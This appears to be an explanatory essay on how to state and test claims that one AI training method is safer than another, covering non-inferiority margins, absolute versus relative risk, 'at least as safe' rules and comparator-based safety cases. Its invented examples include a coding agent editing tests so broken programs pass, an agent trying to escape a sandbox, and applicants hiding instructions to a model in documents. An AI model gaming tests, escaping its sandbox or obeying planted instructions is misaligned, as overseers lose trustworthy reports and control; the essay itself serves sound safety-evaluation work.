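Suppose a developer prefers RL for a coding agent because it is cheaper, and would accept a cheating rate up to 1 percentage point higher than with SFT. The developer gives the RL and SFT agents the same number of attempts and counts how often each cheats.

| Attempts per agent | RL | SFT | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Non-inferior? |
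|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 (0.05 to 0.95) | Yes |

In the smaller test, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the result is also compatible with RL being 1.9 points worse, so it doesn't show that the two agents are equally safe, as a careless developer might report. In the larger test, RL is significantly worse, but it still counts as non-inferior because the developer had decided that a loss of this size was acceptable.

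If the developer had chosen a margin of 2 points after seeing the results of the smaller test, RL would have passed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting the limit in advance makes this harder. They add that a limit set in advance gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

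A series of non-inferior treatments can end with one that doesn't work. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 5 points. A second drug that cures 56% can pass against the first, a third that cures 52% can pass against the second, and a fourth that cures 48%, fewer than the placebo, can pass against the third. Statisticians call this biocreep. To prevent it, researchers can compare each new drug with the original and set the margin well below the original's known advantage over a placebo.

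If the comparator is weak, even one comparison can lead to accepting an unsafe training method. An RL run that is almost as safe as a badly supervised SFT run may be unsafe, just as a drug that is almost as good as a useless drug is also useless.

A bad treatment can also pass because the trial was poorly run. When many patients stop taking their assigned drug, the two groups become more alike. Commenting on a draft of the ICH addendum, EFPIA, a European drug industry association, objected that including data from after patients stop treatment would probably favour a finding of no difference. That makes it harder to show that a drug works in an ordinary trial, but easier to pass a non-inferiority trial. Suppose RL adds 4 points of harm, but in half the runs the developer abandons RL and finishes with SFT, which removes the added harm. The average difference is then 2 points, so RL passes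 if the margin is 3 points.

### Why a ratio needs absolute figures

A developer who says that a new method "halves the risk" has given a ratio. The same ratio can describe very different benefits.

| Risk with the old method | Risk with the new method | Ratio | Difference in percentage points | Harms prevented in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |

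If the new method costs $1 more per use, the developer pays $1,000 for each harm prevented in the first row and $10 in the second.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms for the same reason. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill roughly ten people a year worldwide, so 5% more would mean about one extra death every two years. Heart attacks kill millions, so 5% more would mean at least 100,000 extra deaths every year.

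A ratio is still worth reporting. In medicine, relative effects often vary less between groups of patients than absolute effects do, so a doctor can apply the ratio to a patient's starting risk. It is unknown whether this works for training methods. A developer that tries it also needs the absolute figures, to see how much the original experiment differed from its own situation.

### At least as safe overall

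Some European transport regulation uses a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good"). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the rule as requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

GAMAB avoids two of the problems with non-inferiority tests. It compares each new system with the state of the art, which is a demanding standard, and it allows no margin by which the new system can be worse. If regulators could measure risk exactly, successive systems that passed could never become more dangerous. In practice, regulators have to allow for measurement error, which brings back a small margin.

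Ziosi and colleagues describe a related idea in risk management, "globally at least equivalent". "Globally" refers to the total risk, so one risk may rise if others fall by at least as much. For example, a new railway signalling system would pass if it were expected to cause one more death a year at level crossings but prevent three in collisions.

Comparing training methods in this way is harder. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL made models forget less than SFT, but a particular RL run might also teach a model to cheat more. To call that model safer or less safe overall, a developer has to decide how much forgetting is as bad as a given amount of cheating. Ziosi and colleagues note that some AI harms, such as economic damage, discrimination and loss of trust, may seem impossible to put on one scale. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk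 unacceptable. When there is no agreed way to weigh the harms, the developer should report a separate claim for each.

### "No worse" when nobody knows the right answers

All these comparisons require someone to recognise a bad outcome. Chen and colleagues designed the MARIA framework in October 2025 for cases where nobody can. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done on bail. An organisation may also refuse to collect the right answers, perhaps because they would show how well its staff perform.

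The framework has three kinds of substitute measure, from which an organisation can choose whichever suit its case. Predictability is how consistently a system answers a repeated or rephrased question. Capability covers benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. "Interaction dominance" comes from games in which the two systems, for example, try to change each other's beliefs or predict each other's next move. One system counts as better overall only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable until someone does more tests or adds assumptions. This is stricter than GAMAB, because a gain on one measure can't make up for a loss on another.

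In January 2026, several of the same researchers turned this approach into a pattern for safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues). The pattern starts from the claim that an AI system is at least as safe as a named comparator on a given task. The developer first shows that the comparison is fair, with the same tasks, data and conditions. The developer then combines the substitute measures and shows that the difference is within a margin, at a stated level of confidence. The developer must also explain why the comparator is suitable, for example by citing its record in use.

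Lee and colleagues applied the pattern to a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. They didn't train the model on past decisions, because then it might have agreed with the officials just by copying them. They tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic bids. Two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8%. They concluded from this gap of −0.2 percentage points that the new process was no worse, and slightly better.

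The evidence for "slightly better" is very thin. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the gap is less than half a bid. With two independent samples of that size, the 95% interval would run from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. (Both arrangements scored the same bids, which could make the interval narrower.)

Lee and colleagues also misapply their margin. Their pattern requires the difference between the two processes to be smaller than the margin, but in the bidding case they compare the AI arrangement's own inconsistency rate, 2.8%, with a limit of 5%. This tests the AI arrangement against a fixed threshold, so the result would be the same however consistent the humans were. If 5 points had been the margin for the difference, the AI arrangement could have passed while being inconsistent almost 8% of the time, more than twice the human rate.

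Two reviewers who both favour large companies will agree with each other and still treat small companies unfairly, so consistency doesn't show that their decisions are correct either. Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result in a similar case, where an AI system replaced one of two people reviewing applications. A human and the AI generally agreed less than two humans did, and scores shifted in a way that might favour large suppliers. The AI also brought new risks, such as applicants hiding instructions to the model in their documents.

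The biggest weakness of comparing against an existing process is that the process may itself be unsafe. Chen and colleagues assume that the risk from two human reviewers is tolerable, though they admit that people rarely measure the risk of such processes. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that "no worse than" claims often leave out whether anyone has established that the comparator is safe. One of their own example arguments has the same fault. It concludes that a new language model is safe and acceptable because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This doesn't follow unless ChatGPT and Gemini are themselves acceptably safe for the same use.

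### Three complete versions of "RL is less safe"

Someone who says that RL is less safe could be making any of three claims. Each might be stated in full like this, with invented results.

Here is an example of a comparative claim. "We trained one copy of our chat model with RL, using the GRPO algorithm and a reward for passing tests, and another with SFT on programmers' solutions to the same tasks. Both copies solve 60% of a separate set of problems. We gave each copy 10,000 new bug reports in a sandbox where it could edit the tests. The RL copy edited them to make a broken program pass in 3.0% of attempts, and the SFT copy did so in 2.5%. The difference is 0.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.95). We will therefore give our engineers the SFT copy."

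Another company could accept all of this and still choose RL if RL were cheaper and the company had set a margin of 1 point. If its agents couldn't edit the tests, it would know that the result might not apply. It would also know that neither figure shows whether the agents are safe enough to release.

A **threshold claim** can be stated like this: "The chance that this RL run lets the agent break into an outside computer is above our limit of 1%. In a pilot on a simulated network, the agent tried to leave the sandbox in 12 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1%. The full run has a million attempts, so we expect the agent to try to leave at least 3,000 times. Our testers escaped from the sandbox about once in 1,000 tries. We won't start the run until we have a better sandbox."

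If the agent is as good at escaping as the testers, the chance of at least one escape in 3,000 tries is about 95%. This claim doesn't involve another training method, so no other conditions have to be held equal. It does have to specify a harm and a unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. If the developer had set the 1% limit per attempt instead of per run, this run would have passed easily.

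The limit also depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer that counts only break-ins should likewise set a stricter limit than one that counts every serious harm from the run. Koessler and colleagues would also treat the result as one consideration among several, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

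A claim about a mechanism might read, "When our coding agent can edit the tests and gets full reward whenever they pass, RL makes it edit them more often. It edited the tests in 1% of attempts before training and 20% after two rounds. When we locked the tests and changed nothing else, it tried to edit them less often. We will lock the tests in all our coding environments."

This claim compares two RL runs that differ only in whether the tests were locked, so the result supports the explanation that attempts to edit the tests became more common because the tests were editable. If the attempts had become just as common with the tests locked, that explanation would have been wrong. The claim gives the developer a reason to fix the environment, but not to prefer SFT, which can teach the same habit.
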